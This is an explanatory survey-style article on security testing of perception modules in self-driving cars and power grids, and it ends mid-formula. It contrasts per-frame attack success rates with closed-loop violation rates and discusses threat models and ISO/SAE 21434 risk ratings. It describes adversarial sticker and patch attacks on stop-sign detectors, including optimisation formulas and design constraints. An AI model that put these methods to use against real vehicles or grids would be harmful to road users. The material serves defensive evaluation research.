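# Security Testing of AI Components in Cyber-Physical Systems: From the Isolated Perception Module to the Full System

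## Perception, planning and control, and the two levels of security testing

A cyber-physical system is a machine or plant in which software senses and acts on the physical world. Self-driving cars, delivery drones, factory robots and power grids are examples. According to the glossary entry *cyber-physical systems* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the computation and the physical parts together determine how such a system behaves. An engineer therefore cannot predict from the code alone what the machine will do.

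Time matters more here than in an office network. *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Hatami, Pham and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a protection relay in a smart grid that works on a 4-millisecond cycle. A forgery detector that must first collect 15 to 20 seconds of signal is too slow for that loop, however accurate it is.

Many of these machines now depend on a perception module, which turns sensor data into statements about the world, such as "stop sign, 20 metres ahead". The module usually contains trained neural networks. These networks make mistakes, and an attacker can cause mistakes deliberately. The harm from a deliberately caused mistake depends on how the rest of the machine responds to it.

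### One stop sign, from camera frame to brake

Take a car that drives itself at 30 mph, about 13 metres per second, towards an intersection with a stop sign. It is a modular system, with separate perception, planning and control parts and defined interfaces between them. (Some newer designs put a single trained model in place of the separate parts.)

The camera produces a frame, which is a grid of pixels. An object detector, a neural network trained to find objects in images, takes the frame and returns a list of boxes, each with a label ("stop sign", "pedestrian") and a confidence score. A simple detector processes each frame independently, so detecting a sign in one frame doesn't affect whether it detects the sign in the next.

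The tracker provides continuity by linking detections over successive frames. *Perception component design*, part of the documentation for the open-source driving system Autoware, describes the usual arrangement. The tracker gives each detected object an identity and estimates its velocity, and a prediction step then estimates where moving objects are likely to go. Another function uses the tracks to retain objects that the detector briefly misses. The tracker is important in the stop sign example, but prediction has little role because the sign does not move.

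The planner receives the list of objects, the car's own position and speed, and usually a map. It chooses a path and a speed profile, together called a trajectory. In Autoware's *Planning component design*, the trajectory usually covers the next 10 seconds at 0.1-second intervals, or roughly a hundred points, each with a position, velocity and acceleration. For our car, the velocities fall to zero at the stop line.

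Next, the controller compares the trajectory with the car's actual motion and issues commands to correct the difference. According to Autoware's *Control component design*, each command contains a target steering angle and its rate of change, a target velocity, a target acceleration, and a target jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). An adapter then looks up which accelerator or brake setting produces the target acceleration in that vehicle, and the vehicle applies it.

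By the time the next frame arrives, the car has moved, but the command has slowed it slightly, so the sign fills a little less of the image than it otherwise would. Engineers call this a closed loop because the system's actions change what its sensors pick up next. Recorded video doesn't create a closed loop, since its frames stay the same whatever the software decides.

The loop can work for or against safety. If the detector misses the sign at 40 metres and finds it at 35, the car still has plenty of room to stop, and the error does not affect its behaviour. But physical dynamics can also amplify a failure before anything corrects it, as Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From bits to atoms*, a survey of safety in robots and other AI systems with bodies. At 30 mph the car needs around 15 metres to brake. If perception first reports the sign at 10 metres, the car crosses the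 line even though the report is correct.

The car in this example has no map entry for the stop sign or stop line and relies on its camera to detect the sign. Not every automated car works this way. Autoware's stop-line function uses stop lines and stop signs recorded in the map, so a sticker on the physical sign would not change its input.

### Deliberate attacks and ordinary failures

An adversarial example is an input crafted to make a trained model err. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the NIST taxonomy of the field, define it as a modified sample that induces misclassification or misbehaviour once the model is in use. They trace the term to work on image classifiers from 2013, which set the attacker's task up as an optimisation problem. Given an image x, a model f and a wrong label t, find the change δ that solves

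minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to f(x + δ) = t.

The attacker looks for the smallest change to the pixels, measured by Euclidean length, that makes the model give the answer the attacker wants. The change can be so small that a person looking at the altered image may notice nothing.

Attacks on road signs are less subtle. Vassilev and colleagues describe one that used black and white stickers to defeat a sign classifier. Object detectors are harder to attack than classifiers because the attacker must fool the model in many candidate boxes at several scales. In the physical world, the pattern must also work despite changes in distance, angle and light. Attacks on stop signs usually aim to make the sign disappear, so that the detector returns no box for it.

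*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) objects to the scenario in which an attacker uses stickers to hide a stop sign from a self-driving car. Stop signs can be missing or go undetected without an attacker. Wind blows them over, some intersections that should have one don't, and even the best detectors miss some of the signs that are there. The car's designers must already build a control system that copes with all this, so it is unclear what the attacker adds.

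The objection has force, because a car that can handle an intersection whose sign is missing may also handle one whose sign an attacker has hidden, and a car that can't has a safety problem even without attackers. Still, attacks and ordinary misses differ in how often they occur and in who chooses the occasion. A manufacturer can estimate the rate of ordinary misses by driving many miles. That estimate is little help in predicting the success of an attacker who chooses the intersection, the hour and the pattern, and who can keep trying patterns until one works.

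Safety traditionally concerns random faults and unintended interactions, while security concerns deliberate hostile action. Vassilev and colleagues cover only security and leave plain inaccuracy out of their taxonomy. Feng and colleagues argue that in machines with bodies, the two kinds of problem often have similar consequences. For example, an attacker's laser pulse and an unlucky reflection can trigger the same failure in a lidar, the laser scanner that many automated vehicles use to measure distance. The planner receives the same wrong data either way. Evidence about how a car handles ordinary perception errors therefore also bears on how it handles attacks, provided the errors resemble those an attacker would choose.

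### One attack, two scores

To find out how dangerous a stop sign with an adversarial pattern is, a researcher can test it at two levels. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a review of 53 papers on attacks and defences in automated driving, gives the standard definitions of these levels.

A component-level test attacks one module and scores only that module's output. It leaves out the tracker, the planner and the controller, and does not close the loop. For the stop sign, the researcher runs the detector on images of the altered sign and reports the share of frames in which it fails as the attack success rate.

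A system-level test runs the attacked module with the rest of the system in closed loop and scores physical behaviour. The researcher lets the car drive up to the sign many times, on a track or in a simulator, and calculates the violation rate, which is the share of runs in which the car crosses the stop line. Researchers run these tests much less often than tests of the isolated module.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, scored the same attacks both ways. They printed full-size adversarial stop signs, set them beside a real road, and filmed them with a phone from 45 metres down to 4 metres along the line a car would drive. They divided the approach into nine distance bands and used at least 400 frames per band to measure how often each detector found the sign. The RP2 attack on YOLO v2, an older detector, had an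 overall success rate of 71.2%.

The researchers measured the system-level effect in a driving simulator. The simulator provides the sign's true position, so they started with correct detections and deleted them at random, at the rates they had measured on the road for each distance. The remaining detections went to a tracker, a planner and a controller, which drove the car. In ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph, the car stopped properly every time, for a violation rate of 0%. The other attacks in the study also caused no violations.

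How can 71.2% and 0% describe the same sign? Part of the answer lies in the measured rates themselves.

| Distance to the sign | Clean sign detected | Sign with RP2 pattern detected |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% |
| 20–25 m | 0% | 0.1% |
| 25–45 m (four bands) | 0% | 0% |

The 71.2% is the average share of misses over the nine bands. The same average for the clean sign is 66.4%. This detector finds almost nothing beyond 20 metres, with or without the pattern, and the 71.2% includes all of those misses as attack successes. The pattern substantially increases misses only in the last ten metres, mostly in the last five. Wang and colleagues report that the tracker was always following the sign by then, before the car reached its minimum braking distance.

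The 0% violation rate comes from thirty runs, so it is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10% at the 95% confidence level. The random deletion may also make the car look safer than it is. It treats each frame as a separate draw, but a real detector probably misses in streaks because neighbouring frames look alike, and a long streak would make a tracker lose the sign.

Shen and colleagues found a similar contrast with a different method. They placed adversarial signs inside the simulated world, so that the detector worked on rendered images, and tested 45 combinations of speed, lighting and weather. An attack called ShapeShifter hid the sign in more than 90% of frames within 10 metres. It could make the car run the stop line at 10 mph, but it failed from 15 to 30 mph. A slower car spends more frames close to the sign, enough for the tracker to drop it. A researcher could not predict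 this from the per-frame success rate, which does not account for speed.

Simulated images may not produce the same detection results as real ones, so Shen and colleagues compared the simulated results with those from 20 real approaches to a ShapeShifter sign. The two sets of results correlated at 0.75 on average. This is decent support for using the simulator, although results can correlate even when their levels differ.

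### The two gaps

Shen and colleagues explain such mismatches by two gaps, one on either side of the model.

The gap on the input side, which they call the system-to-AI gap, is between what an attacker can do in the world and what reaches the model's input. The optimisation problem above assumes an attacker who can set pixels, but a person at the roadside with a printer, some tape and perhaps a ladder must find a physical change that still works after the weather, the lens and the approaching car have altered how it looks. Working back from a successful change in the model's input to something one can make is a hard problem in its own right. Vassilev and colleagues describe the same difficulty with malicious software, where the altered input must still correspond to a possible program. For images, attackers narrow the gap by optimising the pattern over a range of viewpoints instead of a single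 photograph.

The AI-to-system gap is on the output side, between a model error and harmful behaviour. The stop-sign results above show this gap, since the detector made errors, often many, and the car still stopped. Shen and colleagues give two general reasons why an error may not lead to harmful behaviour: the missed object may be too far away to matter yet for emergency braking, or a later module such as the tracker may tolerate the miss.

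Experiments differ in which of the two gaps they cross. Editing pixels in stored photographs crosses neither. Filming a printed sign and scoring the detector crosses only the input-side gap, while feeding chosen errors straight into the tracker or planner, without a physical attack, crosses only the output-side gap. Wang and colleagues covered both gaps in two separate steps, using a table of detection rates to link the road tests to the simulator.

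Redesigned attacks can also weaken the protection that the output-side gap provides. After finding no violations, Wang and colleagues redesigned the attacks around the vehicle's braking and the distances relevant to it, and the violation rate rose by around 70%. The earlier zero results applied only to those attacks on that system at ordinary speeds. Neither those results nor the 71.2% figure established whether the car was secure.

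Someone who has only a component-level test result may not be able to tell how the full system will behave. If a detector misses an altered stop sign in most frames, for example, whether the car runs the sign may also depend on the tracker, the planner, the brakes and the road. The same difficulty arises for drones, robots and power grids.

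## Why the perception module is tested first

Most security research on automated driving starts with a component-level test of perception, and much of it never tests the full system. Shen and colleagues surveyed papers from 2017 to 2021 and counted 63 entries, listing some papers more than once because they attack or defend several components. Of these entries, 90.5% included a component-level test and 25.4% a system-level test, which works out to 47 with only a component-level test, 10 with both and 6 with only a system-level test. For camera object detection, the most heavily studied component, the system-level share was 7.4%. Over 86% of the works targeted perception, and none targeted prediction or planning.

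Researchers have tested the perception module in isolation since the field began. The earliest paper in the survey, from 2017, argued that nobody needed to worry about adversarial examples in object detection for autonomous vehicles. Two papers disputed this in 2018 by presenting physical patterns that fooled detectors. According to a list in *PASS* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2022), which describes a simulation platform for security tests, all three papers evaluated only the detector, without running a self-driving car's full software.

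These counts are now several years old, and later surveys do not repeat them on the same terms. The closest is *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, by Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2024). They searched publications from January 2017 to January 2024, read 50 shortlisted papers in full, and kept 21 in which an attack on a trained model led to a reported failure of the whole vehicle. They also dropped papers for other reasons, such as attacking the sensor hardware instead of a model, so the 42% they kept is not a rate of system-level testing. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, by Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), lists six earlier works with successful physical attacks on traffic sign recognition. Two of the six had tried their attacks on a commercial car, and each had tried only one car model.

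Some newer work starts with the full system. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites the gap between component and system results as a main reason for testing on hardware in closed loop. But researchers have offered several reasons for testing perception alone first, some better than others.

### Access from the roadside

An outsider can change what a car's camera sees by putting up a poster. To give the planner a false list of objects, the same person must fool perception first or gain access to the car's software. Shen and colleagues give this as the reason attacks concentrate on perception. In their survey, 63.0% of attacks altered the physical surroundings, 27.8% interfered with a sensor, and 11.1% required access to the car's software or its development.

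This reason is sound if the attacker stands at the roadside, although even then the attacker can target other modules. False satellite signals can mislead localisation, the module that estimates the car's position. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, a review of 121 papers on cars, ground robots and drones, list such attacks, along with others that enter through prediction and planning, the modules Shen and colleagues had found untouched. For example, an attacker can drive a real car in a way that makes the victim's software predict the wrong path, or place an object where it makes the planner brake. Perception may work correctly in both cases, and testing it would then reveal no fault.

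The argument from access fails against an attacker who is already inside the software. Shen and colleagues point out that a compromised process can send false messages directly to prediction or planning. Those messages don't have to describe a physically possible scene.

### Tracing a failure to its cause

Suppose a car runs an altered stop sign in a full-system test. The detector may have missed the sign, the tracker may have dropped it, or the planner may have started braking too late. If a researcher runs the detector alone on matched images and changes only the pattern on the sign, the pattern explains any drop in detections.

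In *CPS*, a poster for a research project on learning-based control, Matni, Pappas and Daniilidis list easier verification among the benefits of modular systems, though they put "easily" in quotation marks. They describe end-to-end systems as opaque and hard to troubleshoot.

Experiments by Wang, Xie and colleagues show how hard diagnosis becomes without isolation. They took three published attacks for hiding signs, generated the patterns on two public detectors, and tried them on four production cars. Each car recognises stop signs or speed-limit signs, and one recognises both, which made 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and sign type. The researchers scored whether the car displayed the sign to its driver when it should. The attack had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations.

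To find out which part of the car had resisted the attacks, the researchers showed an ordinary sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present. The researchers suggest that this memory may be a major reason the attacks failed. It can't be the whole explanation, because the fourth car showed no such memory and still resisted every attack, while two attacks succeeded against one of the cars that had it. Testing each car's detector on its own would help settle this, but the manufacturers keep the detectors closed.

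Testing a module in isolation can also miss failures that involve several modules. Zhang, Luo and colleagues describe an attack in which a laser makes a lidar report a vehicle that isn't there. Faking an object within 5 metres, close enough to trigger hard braking directly, is difficult against modern sensors, but faking a vehicle at medium range is easier. If the fake vehicle appears to move, the prediction module may predict that it will enter the car's path, and the planner then brakes hard. A test of the lidar detector would record a false object at a distance that seems harmless, because the danger arises only when the prediction module processes the false track as it would a real one.

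### Cost and repetition

A component-level test needs images, a model and a computer, while a road test needs a car, a safe place to drive it and people to run the test. In a component-level test, a researcher can also run the same images again after every change.

Shen and colleagues put the cost of a test vehicle at $250,000, a widely circulated figure that comes from Quartz's 2017 article *What it really costs to turn a car into a self-driving vehicle*. In it, one expert gave $250,000 as the extra cost of equipping a car, while carmakers and industry researchers usually said $8,000 to $10,000. Newer figures vary just as much depending on what they include. The University of Michigan's *B-ROVERette*, which describes a one-tenth-scale test vehicle, puts the cost of full-scale ones at more than $200,000. In 2026 the University of Oklahoma described a prototype system that would convert an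 ordinary car with about $1,000 worth of hardware. That system is unfinished, so the figure doesn't show that a laboratory can now buy a comparable test vehicle for about $1,000.

Wang, Xie and colleagues borrowed and rented cars instead of buying them, but ran into other limits. They drove at 5 mph on an empty rooftop car park, on sunny afternoons, and could manage only three runs for each combination. Three runs give little information about any one attack. An attack that works 60% of the time would fail in all three runs about one time in sixteen. The researchers mention more than thirty runs per combination as a way to get usable statistics, but they did not have the resources for that many.

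The cost of cars and car parks is a good reason to avoid road tests but a weaker reason to avoid system-level tests, because a simulator can also close the loop. Shen and colleagues rate real vehicles above simulation only for fidelity, and rate simulation higher for affordability, safety, flexibility, speed and reproducibility. By 2022, Hu and colleagues had built 45 stop-sign scenarios and almost 1,000 traffic-light scenarios, and more than 100 teams had entered security contests on early versions of their platform. *AD²* (2026), a study of attacks on end-to-end driving systems, adds that road tests may never cover every scenario, however much money is available.

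Simulation also takes work, because researchers must modify the simulator to place an adversarial sign in the scene or tamper with a sensor. When Shen and colleagues asked five winning contest teams for feedback, two suggested an online service because the platform needed so much computing power. Component-level tests still require the fewest resources, but by 2022 the price of a car no longer explained why a study had no closed-loop test.

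### One model in many products

A weakness found in one model may affect every product that contains it. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, makes this point about general-purpose image encoders such as CLIP, which turn a picture into numbers that other models use. Developers build many different systems on the same few encoders, so a robot maker that downloads one has good reason to read security tests that others have run on it.

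The argument depends on the product containing the tested model. With closed commercial products, an outsider usually doesn't know whether it does, and has to hope that a pattern made for a public model will transfer, meaning that it will also fool the hidden one. The three attacks that Wang, Xie and colleagues tested had an average transfer rate of 51.6% in the original papers, but only 6.67% on the commercial cars.

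Attacks with higher published success rates did not always work better on the cars. The attack with the highest rate, 89.8%, failed on every car. The attack with the lowest, 18.9%, hid the stop sign from one car in all three runs when the researchers generated it on one of their two public detectors.

The rates in the original papers are based on a detector's output and those from the car tests on what the driver saw, so some of the drop may come from the cars' memory and other processing rather than from differences between the models. Either way, breaking a public detector does not show that any particular product is vulnerable. The case for testing shared models is much stronger when a manufacturer confirms that it uses them.

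### Errors as inputs to later tests

A component-level test can also provide data for a system-level test. For example, Wang and colleagues used the road measurements from their component-level test in a simulator.

The perception module test has to record the data needed for the full-system test. Hu and colleagues ran a contest in which teams designed a patch for the side of a simulated truck to make an automated car fail to detect the truck and crash into it. One patch had a success rate of over 60% against the detector but caused no crash, because it could not fool the tracker. The few patches that caused collisions fooled the detector over consecutive frames. A single success rate does not show how the misses are spread over time, so it would be a poor input to a simulation of the whole car.

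Zhang, Luo and colleagues describe an error more fully, using six attributes to follow it through a vehicle. These include how precisely the attacker controls the error, how continuously it lasts from frame to frame, and how far from the vehicle it takes effect. A success rate mainly concerns continuity. Under their rules, an attack that works in fewer than 90% of frames cannot start with the top grade even for continuity.

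Testing perception first makes sense if the researcher collects this information and then uses it. Staged programmes plan for that use from the start. This reason does little to justify a study that only reports one percentage.

### Is the order only a matter of convenience?

A critic could accept much of this and still suspect that researchers start with perception because it is easy. The best evidence for that suspicion comes from neighbouring fields. Drawing on two other surveys, Shen and colleagues report that 100% of attack studies on drones and 94% of those on speech recognition and speaker identification included a system-level test. They conclude that driving research, where such tests are less common, is lagging behind.

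This is partly because drone researchers were often attacking something other than the perception module. More than half of the drone attacks (53.8%) went through software or communications, such as the link to the ground station or the video feed to the pilot. An attack on a radio link involves no perception model to test separately, so the obvious experiment is to see what the drone does. A small drone is also much cheaper than a test car, and crashing one in an empty field is unlikely to hurt anybody.

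Shen and colleagues note that most attacks on speech recognition use sound, which researchers can easily modify and test digitally. The recogniser turns audio into text or a command, so there is often little system beyond it, and no tracker or braking distance to consider. A system-level test may therefore take little more work than a component-level one, which makes the 94% figure weak evidence that speech researchers are more diligent.

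These differences explain a good deal, but not the pattern within driving research. A test car costs the same whichever module the researcher attacks, yet system-level tests were especially rare for camera object detection. The 7.4% is consistent with 2 entries out of 27, which would leave 14 out of 36, or 39%, for all the other components combined.

Some of this gap probably comes from habits inherited from earlier adversarial research. Half of the attacks in the survey changed the surface texture of an object. Shen and colleagues think this method is popular because it adapts the pixel changes of general adversarial research directly to physical objects. In that earlier research, the model was often the only thing under study, so scoring its answers on images completed the experiment. Scoring the model's answers is not enough when the model is part of a car.

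Convenience is a good reason to test the perception module first, since an attack that cannot fool the detector on its own is seldom worth taking to a test track. But it does not justify stopping there, and in 47 of the 63 entries the module test was the only one. Shen and colleagues warn that progress measured this way may be meaningless at the system level. Attackers could keep raising the per-frame success rate, and defenders could keep lowering it, without changing what a car does on the road.

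### What each result establishes

A successful attack on a component does not imply harm to the system, as the stop-sign results showed.

An error in perception does reach the next module, but the vehicle may not behave differently as a result. Surveys sometimes suggest a closer connection between perception errors and vehicle behaviour. For example, Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri (2025), in *Securing (vision-based) autonomous systems*, write that a weakness in perception "rarely remains isolated", because its outputs feed planning and control with little human oversight.

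A component can pass its test and still be part of an unsafe system. The attacker may use another route, such as false satellite signals, or the planner may react badly to errors too small to count as failures in the test. The test may also measure the wrong property. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues describe SlowTrack, an attack that slows camera perception by inserting fake boxes and that caused crashes with a 95% success rate. A test that counted only missed objects would not detect the delay.

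The four possible results support narrower conclusions.

| Result | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The attack changes the component's output | The module can give this wrong output under the tested conditions | Whether the vehicle behaves differently |
| The attack leaves the component's output unchanged | This attack does no harm through this module under those conditions | Other attacks, routes and conditions |
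| The attack causes a violation in the full system | This system can fail under this attack | Which module to repair |
| The attack causes no violation in the full system | The system tolerated the attack in those runs | Rare failures, redesigned attacks and other vehicles |

The second row contains the only strict inference from the component to the system. If an attack acts only through the detector and does not change the detector's output, the rest of the car receives the same input as it would without the attack. The output has to stay the same in every respect that later modules use, including position, confidence and timing. Showing only that the sign was still detected is a weaker finding, because a detector could find the sign in every frame but place it several metres too far away.

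Partial success is harder to interpret because its meaning depends on what the attacker wants. Wang, Xie and colleagues consider a car that remembers any sign it has detected once. An attack that works in half of the frames has a component-level success rate of 50%. Since the car needs only one detection, that attack fails completely if the goal is to hide a real sign and succeeds completely if the goal is to create a fake one.

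A successful component-level attack has practical consequences even when nobody has tested the full system. If a manufacturer's safety case relies on the detector finding stop signs reliably at 20 metres, one repeatable attack at that distance undermines the safety case. The manufacturer then has to repair the detector or show, by testing the whole car, that the missed signs don't matter.

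## How a threat model is scoped for one component

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and what the tester assumes is safe. A component-level result means little without one, because the same detector may withstand an outsider who has only a roll of tape but fail against an attacker who has a copy of its weights, the learned numbers that determine its output.

Many papers don't state their threat model. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues reviewed 21 papers and often had to infer the threat model from the description of the algorithm. At first, they disagreed most about how much each attacker was assumed to know.

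### From the harm to the entry point

A threat model for one component starts with the harm to the system, because that harm determines which component errors matter. Suppose the harm is that a car crosses a stop line without stopping. For perception to cause this, the detector must miss the stop sign until the car is too close to brake. If the harm were a sudden stop on an open road, the relevant error would be detecting a stop sign that isn't there, which a test of hidden signs would not measure.

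The next decision is where the attacker gets in. The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues helps by separating attacks during training from attacks on the finished model. It also sorts attackers' goals into three groups: making the model unavailable or slow, making it give wrong answers, and extracting private information from it. An attacker may control the training data, the model's parameters, its source code or the inputs it receives in use, or may only be able to query the model. The taxonomy also covers whether the attacker can set the training labels.

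An attacker who puts a sticker on a stop sign wants the model to give a wrong output and controls only part of its input, through the sign's surface and the camera. Malware on the car's computer could cause the same missed detection but would require a different test. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues consider attacks from outside the vehicle the easiest to mount, followed by tampering with the model's input from inside the system, and then tampering with its training data.

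### What the attacker knows

Researchers describe an attacker's knowledge of the model as white-box, black-box, or grey-box. In Vassilev and colleagues' definitions, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals, but may be able to send it inputs and see the outputs. A grey-box attacker knows something in between, such as the model's parameters but not its training data.

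People use the labels loosely. Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, call their attacker white-box because the attacker has the vision model's weights. By the example above, that attacker would be grey-box. Even Vassilev and colleagues drop the training data from the definition when they discuss white-box attacks on finished models. A tester should therefore list what the attacker has, whichever label they use.

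The label can also differ between the model and the system around it. An attacker who has downloaded an open-source detector but knows nothing about the rest of the car's software is white-box on the model and black-box on the system. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues found this combination to be the most common in their set of 21 papers. A later attack, in *Dynamic Deception* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026), is black-box on the model because it assumes no access to the target's own model and makes its pattern on a substitute detector. The paper classes the attack as grey-box on the system because it uses partial knowledge of the hardware, matching the training images to the camera settings of the target driving software.

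Few real attackers have a model's weights, but Vassilev and colleagues give the standard reason for assuming a white-box attacker, which is to test the system against the worst case. The assumption may also be more realistic than it looks. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) describes an attacker who buys a spare control unit on the parts market and studies it in a laboratory without a time limit. An open debug port can let the attacker copy the software, and physical measurements of a running chip can reveal a model's parameters. A manufacturer that assumes the weights are secret is relying on its hardware protection, so somebody has to check that protection.

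Real attackers may also use simple image edits instead of solving an optimisation problem. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had made them by cropping, masking or blurring images. The study covers one product in another field, but it is a reason to include crude changes, such as mud or tape, in a test of road signs.

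### Adaptation, and the parts assumed honest

"Adaptive" has two meanings in this literature. Wong and colleagues call their attack non-adaptive because the attacker cannot change the pattern after putting it up. Vassilev and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one designed with knowledge of the defences. An attacker who designs a pattern to beat a known defence and then leaves it on a wall is adaptive only in the second sense.

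Anyone testing a defence needs to allow for an attacker who knows about it. Vassilev and colleagues cite work in which researchers broke 13 published defences by designing attacks specifically against them. The defences had looked sound against attacks that weren't tailored to them.

The last decision is which parts to assume are honest, meaning that the attacker does not control them. For a roadside attacker, these usually include the car's software, its map and its other sensors. The table below lists every decision for the stop sign alongside the threat model of Wong and colleagues.

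| Decision | Roadside attacker hiding a stop sign | Attacker in Wong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to the system | The car crosses the stop line without stopping | The car stops wrongly or leaves its lane |
| Component error | The detector misses the sign until the car is too close to brake | The model outputs a path or command that stops or misdirects the car |
| Entry point | The face of the sign, seen by the camera | A road, sign or building in a public place |
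| Knowledge of the model | Weights | Weights |
| Knowledge of the system | Typical speeds and rough camera height | No access to the controller, rules or other sensor inputs |
| Physical means | A printed pattern that leaves the sign readable to people | A printed patch, which need not be inconspicuous |
| Ability to adapt | Knows the detector's defences, but cannot change the pattern once it is up | Cannot change the patch once it is up |
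| Assumed honest | Training data, software, map, timing, other sensors, remote-operator link | Model, code, configuration, GPS and lidar readings |

The component errors differ because Wong and colleagues attacked driving software in which a trained model turns images directly into a path or driving commands, so there is no list of objects from which a sign could go missing. Their attacker also designs the patch without knowing how the controller and the GPS-based rules will affect the model's output, and in some of their tests those parts overrode it.

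Their method uses more information than their threat model allows the attacker. To make the patches, they ran the target software through the chosen location several times in a simulator and recorded what its camera saw. They also used the camera's exact position and optics to calculate how a patch would look in each image. A real attacker would have to get this information from a similar car or estimate it. *Dynamic Deception* would class an attack that uses such knowledge of the camera as grey-box on the system.

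The two attackers also differ in whether they need to avoid attention. Wong and colleagues reason that nobody has to be deceived because the car drives itself. That is reasonable for a patch that has to work once, but a pattern on a public stop sign may have to stay up for days, and a passer-by could report it.

### From pixels to printed surfaces

A roadside attacker, who cannot set pixels directly, needs one pattern that works in every frame as the car approaches. *Dynamic Deception* uses a common way of writing this problem, called expectation over transformation:

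p̂ = arg max over p of E [ P(y | A(x, t, p)) ]

Here p is the pattern, x is a street image and t is a random transformation, such as a change of size or angle. A pastes the transformed pattern into the image, and y is the output that the attacker wants. The attacker looks for the pattern that works best on average (E) over many images and transformations. The formula does not require the change to the image to be small. Instead, the attacker is limited by where the pattern can go and what a printer can produce.

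The area available for the attack pattern is often the tightest limit. *Dynamic Deception* disguised a false stop sign as a red flower on a pedestrian's T-shirt. A single pedestrian never made the simulated car stop in ten runs, but the car did stop when the pedestrian was enlarged until the flower was as big as a real stop sign. Splitting the pattern between two pedestrians of normal size worked in at most half of the runs, and only when they walked along with the car.

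A printer cannot reproduce every colour, sunlight washes colours out, and a distant camera blurs fine detail. Wong and colleagues therefore penalise patterns that are hard to print or change abruptly from one pixel to the next, and they blur the patch and adjust its colours before testing it on the model. If the pattern also has to look innocent, the attacker has less freedom. *Dynamic Deception*, for example, adds a penalty for every departure from the photograph of the flower.

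These limits affect what a tester can conclude from a purely digital experiment. A detector that withstands a thorough search over all possible changes to the sign's pixels should also withstand printed changes, but one that fails may still withstand anything a person could print. The tester also assumes a range of transformations, so a test with a pattern optimised only for clear daylight gives little information about how the detector performs in rain or at night.

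### The same decisions for a power grid

Attacking a power grid is hard for a different reason. *On Credibility of Adversarial Examples against Learning-Based Grid Voltage Stability Assessment*, by Song, Tan and colleagues, studies a neural network that predicts whether a grid's voltages will recover after a fault. The network uses one second of readings from 39 buses, the points where lines, generators and loads connect, in a simulated grid modelled on New England's. Each bus supplies 100 readings, so the input is 3,900 numbers. A missed instability can lead to a widespread blackout, while a false alarm may lead the operator to cut off customers unnecessarily.

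Song and colleagues asked whether each of six published attack methods requires reading the true voltages, changing the reported voltages, knowing the network's internals or having its training data. They gave little weight to the last two requirements because a patient attacker can obtain such information once, perhaps by deceiving an employee, and because four of the six methods worked without knowledge of the network's internals.

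Changing the readings is harder. The researchers allowed changes of up to 20% of the normal voltage. Attacks on 15 or fewer buses never cut accuracy below 84%. With 20 buses, one simple method cut accuracy from above 99% to 45.5%. Random noise within the same 20% limit, applied to all the buses, left accuracy at 99.3%, so the damage came from the design of the changes rather than their size. Song and colleagues conclude that an attacker needs to compromise about half the buses. But they always altered the buses in the same order, and an attacker who chose the most useful ones might need fewer.

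Four of the methods also require the attacker to read the true voltages first, because they calculate a separate change for each case. The attacker would have to intercept the data from every bus, calculate the change and send on the altered values in real time. The other two methods use changes prepared in advance, so they don't need the live readings. Song and colleagues consider these two more credible and compare them to the false-data attacks that grid researchers already take seriously. They exclude an intruder in the control centre who can alter every reading, because that person could falsify the network's output directly.

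A roadside attacker, by contrast, can easily photograph a stop sign and stick something on it, but may struggle to get the detector's weights. A threat model copied from one field to the other would therefore misjudge which of the two is harder.

A threat model also sets how large a change the attacker can make. Song and colleagues treat voltages within about 10% of normal as acceptable after a fault, so a 20% change is large. *QSTAformer* (2025), another study of grid stability, allows changes of only 1% to 5%, which it says are within the normal error of the measuring devices. But it describes its white-box attacker as representing "a fully compromised interface", which mixes what the attacker knows with what the attacker can change. Song and colleagues separate the two, which is more useful because an attacker may have one without the other.

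### Threat analysis under ISO/SAE 21434

Carmakers have less freedom than researchers in drawing up a threat model. UN Regulation No. 155 requires a risk assessment of the vehicle before a new type can be approved, and the industry standard ISO/SAE 21434 describes a method called threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). In Breier and Hou's description, the analyst identifies what needs protection and how an attacker could compromise it, rates the harm to road users, and works out possible attack paths. The analyst then rates how feasible each path is, combines feasibility and harm into a risk value from 1 to 5, and decides what to do about the risk.

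The analysis applies to an "item", which *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026) describes as one or more components that implement a function at the vehicle level. In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) take a camera perception module as their item. One of their threat scenarios is a sticker on a vehicle that makes the network see an empty road. They rate its impact as high, its feasibility as medium because the attacker must get physically close, and the resulting risk as high. These ratings are expert judgements, each justified in a few words, so another team could reasonably rate the scenario differently.

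The choice of rating method can change the result even more. The standard offers three examples, and Breier and Hou show that two of them rate every attack requiring physical access as "very low". One looks only at the type of access. The other multiplies four scores for ease of attack:

E = 8.22 × V × C × P × U

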